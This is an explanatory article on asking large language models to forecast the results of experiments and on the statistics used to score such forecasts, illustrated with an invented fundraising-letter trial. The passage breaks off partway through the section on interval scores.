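# Predicting the results of experiments with large language models, and how the predictions are scored

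## What it means to forecast an experiment

To forecast an experiment is to state what it will find before anyone knows the result. Scientists do this informally whenever they choose one idea to test over another. Since 2020, social scientists have also been able to describe their studies on a public website, the Social Science Prediction Platform, and invite others to predict the outcomes. More recently, researchers have begun to ask for predictions from large language models (LLMs, or "models" for short), which are programs trained on large amounts of text that continue or answer text. Researchers give the model a description of the study and compare its prediction with the result once it is known.

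Most of these experiments are randomized controlled trials. Experimenters randomly assign people to a treatment group, which gets the thing being tested, such as a cash grant or a new kind of letter, or to a control group, which gets the usual thing or nothing. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in every other respect, so a later difference between them comes from either the treatment or chance. The treatment effect is the difference the treatment makes to an outcome, compared with the control group.

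### An invented example: four fundraising letters

Suppose a charity sends the same donation letter every year and wants to know whether any of four new letters would raise more. Letter A follows one family the charity helped. Letter B promises that a sponsor will double every gift. Letter C mentions how many of the recipient's neighbours gave last year. Letter D is the usual letter cut to half its length. The charity draws 4,000 names from its mailing list and randomly assigns them to five groups of 800, one for each new letter and a control group that gets the usual letter. The outcome is the amount each person sends back, recorded as $0 for anyone who sends nothing.

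If the control group gives $5 per person on average and the letter B group gives $7, the measured effect of letter B is $2, a 40% increase. Individual donations vary by far more than $2, since most people give nothing and a few give $50 or $100. The usual measure of this spread is the standard deviation (SD), which is roughly the typical distance between one person's outcome and the average. In this example it is $20. Dividing the effect by the SD gives an effect size of $2 / $20 = 0.10 SD.

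Dividing by the standard deviation puts unlike outcomes on one scale. If the charity had counted donors instead of dollars, and 10% of the control group had donated, the standard deviation of that yes-or-no outcome would be √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.30. A rise of three percentage points, from 10% to 13%, would also be 0.10 SD. The Social Science Prediction Platform makes the same conversion when it ranks its forecasters by average error, because averaging an error in dollars with an error in percentage points makes no sense.

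Part of the $2 may be due to chance, because the same letters sent to a different 4,000 people would have produced somewhat different averages. The standard error is how far a measured effect typically falls from the true effect because of this chance variation. For a comparison of two groups of n people each, it is the standard deviation times √(2/n). With 800 people per group, it is $20 × 0.05 = $1, or 0.05 SD. About 95% of the time, a measured effect is within two standard errors of the true one, so a measured $2 is compatible with a true effect from about $0 to about $4. To halve the standard error, the charity would have to write to four times as many people.

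Even if they knew the true effect of letter B, any forecaster, human or machine, would typically miss the charity's measured figure by about a dollar.

### Why anyone wants the answer early

Experiments are slow and can be expensive, and many turn up little. In one American trial of a guaranteed income, the treatment group received $1,000 a month for three years and the control group $50 a month, so the payments alone came to $36,000 for each person treated. Eva Vivalt (2025), one of the trial's researchers, reported that well-being rose in the treatment group in the first year, but that the team could no longer tell the two groups apart after that. The team could rule out even small changes in most of the main measures of parenting and children's lives. Vivalt added that many experts had expected larger effects.

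Forecasts could help before such a trial starts, by narrowing down which ideas to test. *Predict science to improve science*, which argues for collecting predictions systematically, gives the example of a behavioral research team that is helping a city recruit a more diverse police department and has a dozen ideas for reaching minority applicants. At the charity's 800 people per group, testing all twelve ideas against a control would take 10,400 people. If a forecast could pick out the weakest half of the ideas, dropping them would reduce that number by nearly half.

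Experimenters also need a forecast to decide how many people to recruit, even if they don't call it a forecast. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026) point out that calculations of statistical power (the chance that a study will detect a real effect) depend on a realistic guess at the average treatment effect. A bad guess can make the planned sample far too small or too large, because the number of people needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. If the charity plans for an effect of $2 and the true effect is $1, it needs four times as many people as it planned for.

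Forecasts are also useful after the results are in, because a finding tends to look obvious once people know it. The World Bank's blog Development Impact gives the example of aid programs. When a program works, people find it obvious that giving people things makes them better off, but if it had failed, they would have found that obvious too, because it left other obstacles in place. A forecast written down beforehand records what people expected. It also gives researchers a benchmark other than zero to compare the result with. If experts predicted a large effect and the trial finds none, readers learn something new, and journals may be less inclined to reject the paper for reporting a null result.

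Forecasts could also help with decisions that nobody will ever run a trial for, or that have to be made before a trial could finish. The Agency Fund argues that existing evidence is hard to use even where it is plentiful, because the traditional ways of combining studies into advice are slow, expensive and soon out of date. It is organizing the *Prediction Tournament*, an open contest in forecasting trials from their written plans. The first round opens in December 2026, with $500,000 in prizes for the pilot.

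### How well people do it

The fullest record of human forecasts comes from the prediction platform. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzes all 100 projects that researchers posted there from 2020 to 2024. More than 4,700 people made 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results to compare with the forecasts.

On average, the forecasters expected treatments to work better than they did, but the average forecast was still quite predictive of the actual effect. To see how both can be true, suppose forecasters expect fundraising letters A to D to add $2, $4, $3 and $1, and the true effects are $1, $2, $1.50 and $0.50. Every forecast is twice the true effect, but the forecasts put the letters in the right order, and the gaps between them are in the right proportion. Anyone who knew that forecasters overestimate twofold could correct the forecasts by halving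 them. Real forecasts are much messier, but Vivalt similarly advises funders and researchers who collect forecasts to shrink the predicted effects by about half.

Forecast accuracy depends partly on who makes the forecast. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that academics were more accurate than non-academics, but expertise in the study's field did not improve accuracy further. A panel of motivated repeat forecasters did better than other users. Forecasters who were accurate on one study also tended to be accurate on the next, consistently enough to identify a group of "superforecasters", people who repeatedly make unusually good predictions.

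The more confident people were in their forecasts, the less accurate those forecasts tended to be. This seems to come from differences between people. Vivalt reports that among forecasts by the same person, the more confident ones are slightly better. But better forecasters tend to be less certain in general, and a number of overconfident people reverse the overall relationship.

Averaging many people's forecasts makes them considerably more accurate. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, 208 academic experts forecast the outcomes of an experiment with 15 treatments. Their average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results, where 1 would mean that the two followed a rising straight line exactly. Individual experts were much less accurate, and 96% of them had larger errors than the average forecast. Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. If letter B truly adds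 $2, and one person predicts a gain of $5 while another predicts a loss of 50 cents, they are off by $3 and $2.50, but their average is off by only 25 cents. Averaging more forecasts does not remove optimism that everyone shares.

This optimism can persist despite contrary evidence. The forecasters in *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* expected far too much of the treatment, and learning that an earlier pilot had produced null results did not change their forecasts. Self-described experts in the area were especially resistant to news that the treatment was ineffective. Forecasts were also too high for a more recent trial of whether access to LLMs helps people carry out laboratory work in biology. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median forecaster expected 12% of the group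 without LLMs and 27% of the group with them to succeed at three core tasks. The actual figures were 7% and 5%. Superforecasters came closer than the specialists in biosecurity and virology.

*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compared scientists' predictions with those of simple heuristics and statistical models, and found the scientists consistently no better and often worse. This is compatible with the 0.77, because forecasts can follow the results fairly closely and still add nothing to what a crude rule would have predicted. A language model therefore has to beat the crude rule as well as match the experts.

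### Putting the question to a model

A forecaster needs a description of the study that does not reveal the results. The natural choice is a preregistration, a public, dated description of a study's design and planned analysis that researchers file before they know the results. Some researchers add a pre-analysis plan, a longer document that details the planned statistics.

Another concern with a model is that it may have already read the results. For most models, developers publish a training cut-off, the date after which they say no text entered the training data. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, used these dates to match models with studies. For example, OpenAI gives April 30, 2026 as the cut-off for GPT-6 Astra, so Vivalt tested that model only on papers whose results first became public in May or later. The forecasts were also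 closed-book, meaning the model had no web search or other way to look up the result. Neither precaution is foolproof, because findings sometimes circulate in seminars or on an author's web page well before the paper appears.

There are four common ways to ask. They are different questions, and nothing forces a model's answers to them to agree.

The model can play the recipients. The charity writes a short text in which a Ms. Olson opens letter B, stopping just before the amount she gives, and the model fills in the amount. The charity repeats this with hundreds of other names, does the same for the usual letter, and takes the difference between the two averages as its forecast. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) used this method, varying surnames and titles to represent different people, and reproduced the findings of three classic studies.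 In a fourth test, most of the participants simulated by some models gave the exact values of obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminum. Simulated donors could be unrealistic too, for example if nearly all of them gave $25 when most real people throw the letter away.

The charity can instead skip the role-play and ask the model for the effect directly. It gives the model the whole plan, including all five letters, and asks how many dollars letter B will add per recipient. The model might answer $1.20, perhaps with a range around it. Vivalt used this method, for example to ask by how many percentage points a set of pricing treatments would change the probability that a visitor to a shop buys something. The model has to have learned something about how such interventions usually turn out and how large their effects usually are, but it doesn't have to imitate a donor convincingly.

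A third method is to show the model two written versions of the result and ask which is true. One might read "letter B raised average donations" and the other "letter B left average donations unchanged". Scoring is simple because guessing gets half of these right. But if the false version is clumsy or far-fetched, a model can spot it without knowing anything about donors. The answer also doesn't show how large the effect was, unless the two sentences mention it.

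Finally, the charity can ask which of two letters will do better, A or B. This question is closest to the decision it faces, because it will send only one letter next year and may not care whether the winner adds $1 or $3. Predictions about close pairs are hard to score. If the true effects of two letters differ by 50 cents and the standard error of the comparison is $1, the trial will put them in the wrong order about three times in ten. A model that picked the truly better letter every time would be marked wrong on about 30% of such pairs.

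## Scoring a predicted effect size

Suppose a model has forecast the effects of the charity's four new letters, and the trial is over. Whether the forecasts were good depends on what the charity wanted from them, because forecasts can do very well on one measure and badly on another. *Forecast verification*, an online guide for weather forecasters, distinguishes bias (whether forecasts are right on average), association (how closely forecasts and results follow a straight line), accuracy (how far forecasts are from results) and skill (how much more accurate forecasts are than a simple reference forecast).

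In this example, the true effects are 0.02 SD for letter D, 0.05 for letter A, 0.10 for letter B and 0.15 for letter C. With a standard deviation of $20, that is 40 cents, $1, $2 and $3 per recipient. The model's forecasts are exactly double the true effects, at 0.04, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. For now, we assume the trial measures the true effects without error. In the formulas below, f is a forecast, y is the result, n is the number of forecasts, Σ is the sum over all forecasts, and f̄ and ȳ are the averages of f and y.

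### Direction and order

The crudest score is the share of correct signs:

share of correct signs = (number of forecasts with the same sign as the result) / n

The doubled forecasts get the sign right for all four letters. Predicting that every letter will help would score just as well, so the share of correct signs means little unless it is compared with the share from always guessing the more common sign. The measure also ignores size, so forecasts of 5 cents and $50 are equally right about letter B.

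When effects are small, noise makes this score partly a matter of chance, as it does for close pairs of letters. With the trial's real standard error of 0.05 SD, letter D's measured effect would come out negative about one time in three. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models how proposed changes to a machine-learning program would alter its test score. Every model's share of correct signs rose once the researchers dropped the changes that had made very little difference. This fairly tests whether the models understand the larger changes, but it overstates how useful they would be as advisers, because nobody knows which changes to drop until the experiments have run.

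Correlation uses the sizes as well:

r = Σ(f − f̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(f − f̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

For the doubled forecasts, r is 1. It would still be 1 if the forecasts were ten times the true effects, or if each were $100 too high, because the formula subtracts the averages and divides by the spreads. A high correlation therefore doesn't show how much money any letter will bring in. For example, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports predictions that correlated strongly with the effects but systematically overestimated them.

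Rank correlation applies the same formula to positions in the order, from smallest to largest. When there are no ties, it simplifies to:

rank correlation = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here d is the difference between a letter's forecast rank and its actual rank. If a model swaps letters A and B and gets the other two right, Σd² is 2 and the score is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The penalty is the same whether the two letters differ by a cent or by $5. But one letter with a very large effect can't dominate the score, as it can with ordinary correlation.

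Scoring forecasts on the order of the treatments rather than the size of their effects can change which forecasters do best. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, experts as a group forecast better than non-experts, but not when accuracy meant ranking the treatments correctly.

R² is usually the square of the correlation. It is the share of the variation in the results that a straight line fitted to the forecasts and results accounts for, so it is also 1 for the doubled forecasts. Some authors and software packages use the same symbol for 1 − Σ(f − y)² / Σ(y − ȳ)², which compares the forecasts directly with the results, without fitting a line. The doubled forecasts score −2.6 by that formula, so readers have to check which R² is being reported.

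Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, studied business economists' forecasts of the American economy and considered the squared correlation a poor measure of accuracy. It describes how accurate the forecasts would be after the best straight-line correction. It was also above 0.97 for every set of national output forecasts they examined, which they attributed to the strong upward trend in the series.

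### Size

Scores that measure accuracy start from the gap between each forecast and its result:

mean absolute error = Σ|f − y| / n

mean squared error = Σ(f − y)² / n

The median absolute error is the middle value when all the gaps |f − y| are in order of size. (With an even number, it is halfway between the middle two.)

| Forecasts for D, A, B, C (SD) | Correlation | Mean absolute error | Median absolute error | Mean squared error |
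|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double: 0.04, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.075 | 0.00885 |
| Zero for every letter | undefined | 0.08 | 0.075 | 0.00885 |
| Average effect, 0.08, for every letter | undefined | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.00245 |

The doubled forecasts have the same mean absolute error as forecasting zero everywhere, because twice an effect is as far from the effect as zero is. Forecasting 0.08 for every letter nearly halves that error but doesn't help the charity choose between letters. The correlation between these forecasts and the effects is undefined because the forecasts don't vary.

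The median error doesn't reflect how large the worst misses are. For the newest model in Vivalt's economics study, the median absolute error was 0.053 SD and the mean was 0.098 SD, which suggests that a minority of forecasts were far off. In the mean squared error, a miss twice as large counts four times as much, so a handful of bad forecasts can largely determine the score. Its square root, the root mean squared error, is in the original units.

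The best forecast also depends on the measure. Suppose a forecaster thinks a letter has a 70% chance of doing nothing and a 30% chance of adding 0.10 SD. The mean is 0.03 and the median is 0. Answering 0 gives the lower expected absolute error (0.030, against 0.042 for answering 0.03), while answering 0.03 gives the lower expected squared error (0.0021, against 0.0030). Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, discuss the same conflict in solar power, where none of 32,400 ways of forecasting a plant's output was best on both measures. They argue that the final evaluation should use the measure that matches the forecasters' instructions. Vivalt asked models for the mean, which suits squared error, so the mean absolute errors in the same study may slightly understate how well the models could have done if asked for medians.

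### Skill against a baseline

An error of 0.08 SD is good or bad only in comparison with something. The skill score makes the comparison explicit:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's error / baseline's error)

A skill of 1 means the forecasts are perfect, 0 means they are no better than the baseline, and a negative value means they are worse. The doubled forecasts have a skill of 0 against a baseline that always predicts zero. Against a baseline that always predicts the average effect, their skill is 1 − 0.08/0.045 = −0.78 in mean absolute error and −2.6 in mean squared error.

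The average effect is an unfair baseline, though, because nobody knows it until the trial is over. A common compromise is to predict each result from the average of the others. For example, letter C's forecast would be the average of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. The mean absolute error of this baseline is 0.06, and the doubled forecasts' skill against it is −0.33. Vivalt similarly predicts each paper's effects from the average in the other papers. Such baselines still use results that were unknown at the time of the forecasts, so they may be somewhat too strong.

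The same forecasts can score very differently against different baselines. The mean squared errors Vivalt reports for GPT-6 Astra work out to a skill of 0.47 against a forecast of zero effect and 0.39 against the other papers' average. Vivalt also measured how well meta-analyses (statistical averages of earlier studies) predicted left-out studies in an older collection of development programs. Against their error, Astra's skill would be 0.78. But effects in the older collection were larger, which leaves room for larger errors. Vivalt scaled those effects down to match the newer papers, and against the resulting error Astra's skill is about 0.39.

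Skill scores also help when errors have no common unit. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, showed LLMs the first fifth of a language model's training run and asked them to predict the rest. Some runs track a loss and others a reward, on unrelated scales, so the researchers divided the error on each run by the error of a baseline that repeats the last observed value. Skill is one minus the geometric mean of these ratios. An LLM that halves the baseline's error on one run and doubles it on another therefore has a skill of 0. An ordinary average of the two ratios, 0.5 and 2, would be 1.25, giving a skill of −0.25. The ratio is undefined when the baseline makes no error, so the researchers had to leave out 17 of the 150 runs in one set, whose curves did not move after the observed part.

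### Slope, and errors that a correction would remove

Regression finds the straight line that best predicts the results from the forecasts, y ≈ a + bf. The slope is:

b = Σ(f − f̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(f − f̄)²

For the doubled forecasts, b is 0.5 and a is 0, so halving every forecast makes it perfect. The gaps between forecasts are too wide if the slope is below 1 and too narrow if it is above 1. The slope doesn't measure how tightly the results cluster around the line, so it can be 1 even when the forecasts are nearly useless. It can also be 1 when every forecast is $100 too high.

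Mincer and Zarnowitz showed how these pieces add up to the mean squared error:

mean squared error = (f̄ − ȳ)² + (1 − b)² × Var(f) + (1 − R²) × Var(y)

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation across the letters. For the doubled forecasts, the average forecast is 0.08 too high, which contributes 0.0064. The exaggerated gaps contribute 0.25 × 0.0098 = 0.00245. The last term is zero because R² is 1. The total is 0.00885, as in the table, and about 72% of it comes from the forecasts being too high on average.

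Someone with a record of the forecaster's past work could correct the errors in the first two terms. DellaVigna and Vivalt apply this idea to human forecasts by shrinking them and giving more weight to the more accurate ones. Such corrections don't remove the last term, which was usually the largest of the three in Mincer and Zarnowitz's business forecasts, although the slopes for those forecasts were all below 1.

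Mayer and Yang's "potential" skill score is the skill that forecasts would have after the best straight-line correction. They warn that badly biased forecasts can still have a high potential score. The best correction also can't be calculated without the results, and the charity knows that its multiplier should be 0.5 only because it has them. To correct forecasts for next year's letters, it would need a multiplier from earlier trials and would have to assume that the model will exaggerate by the same amount again.

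### Noise in the result

With noise, the measured result is y = t + e, where t is the true effect and e is a chance error that averages zero and has a typical size of one standard error (SE). Then:

(f − y)² = (f − t)² − 2(f − t)e + e²

Over repeated trials, the middle term averages zero if the chance error is unrelated to the forecast, and e² averages SE². So the expected squared error against the measured result is the squared error against the true effect plus SE².

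The charity's standard error is 0.05 SD, so noise adds 0.0025, slightly more than the average-effect forecast's whole error against the truth. The remedy is to subtract what noise added:

corrected mean squared error = Σ[(f − y)² − SE²] / n

Vivalt applies this correction to the questions with a usable standard error. It lowers GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error from 0.0236 to 0.0145, so noise in the trials accounted for nearly 40% of the apparent error.

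The correction works on average, but it can produce a negative squared error for a single forecast. If the forecast is 0.10 and the measured effect is 0.12, the corrected squared error is 0.0004 − 0.0025 = −0.0021. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) describes a general scheme for such corrections and shows that an alternative correction varies less from one observation to the next.

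Weather researchers use such corrections too. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) compares forecasts with two reference records of past weather that disagree. It scores the forecasts against each record in turn while treating the other as the truth, and so uses the disagreement to estimate the noise.

Subtracting SE² is safe only if the forecast is unrelated to the chance error. A model that has been exposed to the paper can repeat the measured effect, including its chance error. Its squared error is then zero and its corrected squared error is −SE², whereas the corrected error of a forecast equal to the true effect would average zero. A clearly negative corrected error, averaged over many studies, is therefore a reason to suspect leakage (or standard errors that are too large).

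Mean absolute error has no equally simple correction, because the amount noise adds depends on how wrong the forecast is. If the noise follows a bell curve, a perfect forecast has an average absolute error of about 0.8 standard errors, or 0.04 SD here. The doubled forecast for letter C is three standard errors too high, and noise adds almost nothing to its average error because it makes the miss smaller about as often as it makes it larger.

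Noise also pulls skill scores towards zero. If a model's mean squared error against the true effects is 0.0010 and the average-effect baseline's is 0.00245, the model's true skill is 0.59. Noise adds 0.0025 to both errors, so the charity can expect to measure a skill of only 0.29.

Correlation suffers in a similar way. The reliability of the results is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between effects:

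reliability = Var(t) / [Var(t) + SE²]

For letters like the charity's, this is 0.00245/0.00495, or about 0.49. Across many such letters, even perfect forecasts would have a correlation of only √0.49 = 0.70 with the measured effects. Dividing by the same number undoes the damage:

correlation with true effects = observed correlation / √reliability

The correction would raise an observed correlation of 0.60 to about 0.85. Since the true effects are unknown, researchers have to estimate their variance, usually by subtracting the average SE² from the variance of the measured effects. With few studies, or effects that barely differ, the estimate can be so poor that the corrected correlation exceeds 1. It is best to report the uncorrected correlation as well.

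### Two regression lines through the same points

The slope in the formula above is for predicting results from forecasts. A researcher can also predict forecasts from results, but this gives a different line, and its slope has a different meaning.

Imagine an ideal forecaster, whose forecast is always the average result to expect given everything the forecaster knows. The forecaster will still be wrong, by an error u = y − f. But u can't be correlated with f. If high forecasts tended to be too high, for example, the forecaster could improve them by lowering them, and they wouldn't have been ideal. Write Cov for the covariance, the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. Then:

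Cov(f, y) = Cov(f, f + u) = Var(f)

slope of results on forecasts = Cov(f, y) / Var(f) = 1

slope of forecasts on results = Cov(f, y) / Var(y) = Var(f) / Var(y)

R² = Cov(f, y)² / [Var(f) × Var(y)] = Var(f) / Var(y)

The last two lines are equal. For an ideal forecaster, regressing forecasts on results gives a slope equal to R², which is below 1 unless the forecasts match the results exactly.

Suppose a forecaster can tell that the charity's letters D and A are weaker than B and C, but can't tell the letters within a pair apart. The best forecasts are the pair averages, 0.035 and 0.125. Regressing results on forecasts gives a slope of exactly 1, and regressing forecasts on results gives 0.83. Moving the forecasts further apart would make them worse, though the second regression might suggest that the forecaster is too timid, because the largest effect (0.15) got a forecast of only 0.125 and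 the smallest (0.02) got 0.035. The largest results are large partly for reasons the forecaster couldn't see, so forecasts for them will look low in hindsight.

Noise in the trial makes the illusion stronger because it increases the variance of the results, while the expected slope of results on forecasts stays at 1. With the charity's standard error of 0.05 SD, the slope of forecasts on results would drop from 0.83 to about 0.41 for the same forecasts.

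A slope below 1 when forecasts are regressed on results is therefore not, by itself, evidence of underestimation. It should be compared with R². For any forecasts, the slopes in the two directions multiply to R², so dividing R² by the slope of forecasts on results gives the slope of results on forecasts. Bansal and colleagues regressed predicted changes on actual ones and interpreted their best model's slope of 0.61 as underestimation. But their R² was 0.49, so the slope in the other direction is about 0.80, which means the model's predicted changes were, if anything, too spread out.

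Mincer and Zarnowitz put results on the left-hand side of their regression because forecasts come first and people use them to predict what follows. Vivalt's calibration chart likewise groups forecasts by size and plots the average reported effect in each group. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev and colleagues, 1994) reanalyzed three studies of people's stated probabilities and found either overconfidence or underconfidence in the same data, depending on the direction of the analysis.

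### Signs, units and weights

Before computing any score, researchers have to decide which direction of effect counts as positive. This choice can be fairly arbitrary, since one school trial might report attendance and another absences. Reversing the signs of both a forecast and its result doesn't change the error, but it can greatly change the correlation across studies.

The forecaster who predicts 0.08 for all four letters can't tell them apart, but would score better if the charity recorded the effects of letters A and C on the money recipients keep. Those effects would become −0.05 and −0.15, and the forecasts for them −0.08. The forecasts would then have a correlation of 0.87 with the results, although the forecaster knew only that letters raise donations. The baseline would also be weaker, because predicting the new average effect of −0.02 for every letter has a mean absolute error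 of 0.08 instead of 0.045. The same forecasts would go from a skill of 0 to a skill of 0.44.

Coding every outcome so that positive means better avoids this inflation, but a baseline that always guesses "positive" then gets more signs right. The choice of coding hardly affected the baselines' squared errors in Vivalt's data. It could matter more in a collection with a more even mix of directions.

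An error expressed in standard deviations also depends on which standard deviation is used. Vivalt usually uses the spread of outcomes among people, which for the charity is $20. Bansal and colleagues use the standard deviation of the actual changes across all the ideas tried on a task. The charity's equivalent would be the spread of effects among the four letters, which is about $1. The doubled forecasts' mean absolute error of $1.60 is therefore 0.08 standard deviations on Vivalt's scale and about 1.6 on Bansal's.

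Finally, a study with 200 outcomes can count for far more in an average score than one with five. Vivalt averages squared errors within each paper first and then weights every paper equally, which comes closer to measuring how well a model will do on the next paper. Weighting every question equally instead lowers GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error from 0.0213 to 0.0162. But the error from always forecasting zero falls proportionally more, from 0.0400 to 0.0255, so Astra's skill against that baseline drops from 0.47 to 0.36.

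## Scoring probabilities, ranges and written answers

If letter B costs $1 more to print than the usual letter, the charity may only need to know whether it will raise at least $1 more per recipient. A model can give a probability for this, such as 70%. It can also give a range for the effect, pick one of several described outcomes, or write its prediction in a sentence, and each of these four kinds of answer needs its own scoring method.

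### Yes-or-no results

Let q be the stated probability of "yes", and o the outcome, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. The two standard scores are:

Brier score = Σ(q − o)² / n

logarithmic score = −Σ ln(probability stated for what happened) / n

Lower is better for both scores, though some authors drop the minus sign from the logarithmic score, which makes higher better. If the model gives a 70% probability that letter B will meet the threshold and it does, the Brier score is 0.09 and the logarithmic score is 0.36. If letter B doesn't meet it, the scores are 0.49 and 1.20. A prediction of 50% scores 0.25 and 0.69 either way.

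Both scores reward honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but states q. The Brier score to expect is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if q = p. The expected logarithmic score is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope in q, −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), is also zero only at q = p, where the score is lowest.

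Other scores can reward forecasters for giving more extreme probabilities than they believe. If the charity averaged the gaps |q − o|, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect a gap of 0.42 after saying 70%, but only 0.30 after saying 100%. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with first looking, in 1950, for a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit. Statisticians now call a score "strictly proper" if only the honest probability gives the best expected result. Counting forecasts as right when they fall on the correct side of 50% isn't strictly proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that this method can't distinguish between forecasts on the same side, such as 51% and 99%.

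The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when forecasts are close to 0% or 100%. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier score is 0.98 and the logarithmic score is 4.6. After a forecast of 0.01%, the Brier score is barely worse, but the logarithmic score is 9.2. After a forecast of exactly 0%, the logarithmic score is infinite, and so is the forecaster's average from then on. An American flu-forecasting contest avoided this by capping the penalty at 10. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, note that the capped score is no longer proper. A forecaster can cut a very small probability to zero without increasing the penalty and add the difference to a more likely outcome.

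### Calibration, resolution and the base rate

A Brier score combines three things, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy separated in 1973. Group the forecasts by stated probability. Let nₖ be the number of forecasts in group k, qₖ the probability they stated, ōₖ the share of them that came true, and ō the share of all events that happened, or base rate. Then:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

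calibration error = Σnₖ(qₖ − ōₖ)² / n

resolution = Σnₖ(ōₖ − ō)² / n

uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

Calibration error is low if events the forecaster calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Resolution is high if the forecaster sorts events into groups that happen at very different rates. Uncertainty depends only on the events and is highest when half of them happen.

Suppose charities test 100 new letters and 25 of them succeed. One forecaster gave 50 of the letters an 80% chance of success, and 20 of those succeeded. The same forecaster gave the other 50 a 10% chance, and 5 succeeded. A second forecaster gave every letter a 25% chance.

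| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold: 80% or 10% | 0.0800 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.2450 | 0.69 |
| Base rate: always 25% | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.56 |
| Bold, corrected: 40% or 10% | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.1650 | 0.50 |

The bold forecaster knows something useful, since the letters in the first group succeeded four times as often as those in the second. But saying 80% where 40% was right costs more than this knowledge earns, and the result is barely better than saying 50% every time. The base-rate forecaster wins on both scores and is no help in choosing a letter. (Like the average effect, the exact base rate is also something nobody knows until the results are in.)

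Real models make this mistake. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model forecasting whether cancer trials would be completed gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of them. The model scored 0.223, while predicting the base rate for every trial scored 0.193.

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six models, all released in 2024 or 2025, about 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On the later half of the questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while always stating the base rate scored about 0.216, so the models' skill was only 11–15%. A small Qwen model scored 0.234, worse than the base rate. The components of Claude Opus's score were 0.012 for calibration error, 0.034 for resolution and 0.215 for uncertainty. Perfect calibration would have lowered its score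 by only 0.012, to about 0.181. To improve further, it would have had to better distinguish questions that resolved yes from those that resolved no.

Poor calibration can also give a model a bad score even when its probabilities are informative. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models the results of related experiments and asked how likely a biological hypothesis was to hold up in an experiment they hadn't seen. When one hypothesis held up and another didn't, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave the first a higher probability about three times in four. Yet neither had a significantly better Brier score than a forecast of 50% for every hypothesis, mainly because their probabilities were too low overall. Rescaling the probabilities afterwards removed much of the calibration error, but fitting the correction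 requires known results.

### "Will it be statistically significant?"

Papers prominently report whether an effect is statistically significant, which makes it a tempting yes-or-no question. By the usual convention, an effect is significant if its measured value is more than about 1.96 standard errors from zero, so the answer depends on the sample size as well as the size of the effect.

Letter B's true effect is 0.10 SD. With 800 people per group, the standard error is 0.05 SD and the trial has a 52% chance of a significant result. The same letter has a 17% chance with 200 people per group and a 98% chance with 3,200. Letter A, which is half as effective, also has a 52% chance if the charity tests it on 3,200 people per group.

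A model can therefore do well on such questions by noticing which trials are large, without knowing anything about donors. The charity learns little from this because it chose the sample size itself. It would do better to ask for the effect, with a range, and work out the chance of significance from that. If it wants a yes-or-no question, it can ask whether the effect will exceed $1, a bar that stays put when the sample grows. (Noise still affects which side of the bar the measured effect lands on.)

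The same problem affects what counts as a true hypothesis. In one collection that Igoe and colleagues used, the claim that a drug changes a gene's activity counts as supported only if the activity changes by a factor of more than about 1.4 and the adjusted p-value is below 0.05. The unsupported claims include some about genes that the drug doesn't affect and some about genes whose activity did change, but whose measurements were too noisy to confirm it.

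### Ranges

Instead of a single number, a model can give a range that it expects to contain the result 80% of the time. Coverage is the share of results that fall inside:

coverage = (number of results inside their ranges) / n

Coverage for 80% ranges should be close to 80%, but that alone doesn't make the ranges good. A forecaster who knows nothing could get exactly 80% coverage by giving eight letters a range from −10 to 10 SD and two letters a range from 9 to 10 SD. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) therefore recommends making ranges as narrow as possible while keeping the right coverage.

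The ranges also have to allow for noise in the trial. Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about a letter's true effect follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 SD, the same as the trial's standard error. A correct 80% range for the true effect would contain the measured effect only about 64% of the time. Low coverage can mean that the forecaster gave ranges for the true effect instead of the measured one.

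It can also come from optimism. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), an AI agent predicted a range for its next algorithm's score. The actual score fell inside the range only 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the version of the agent. For most versions, the scores outside the range were mainly below it.

The interval score combines width and misses in one number. For a range from l to u that should miss a share α of the results:

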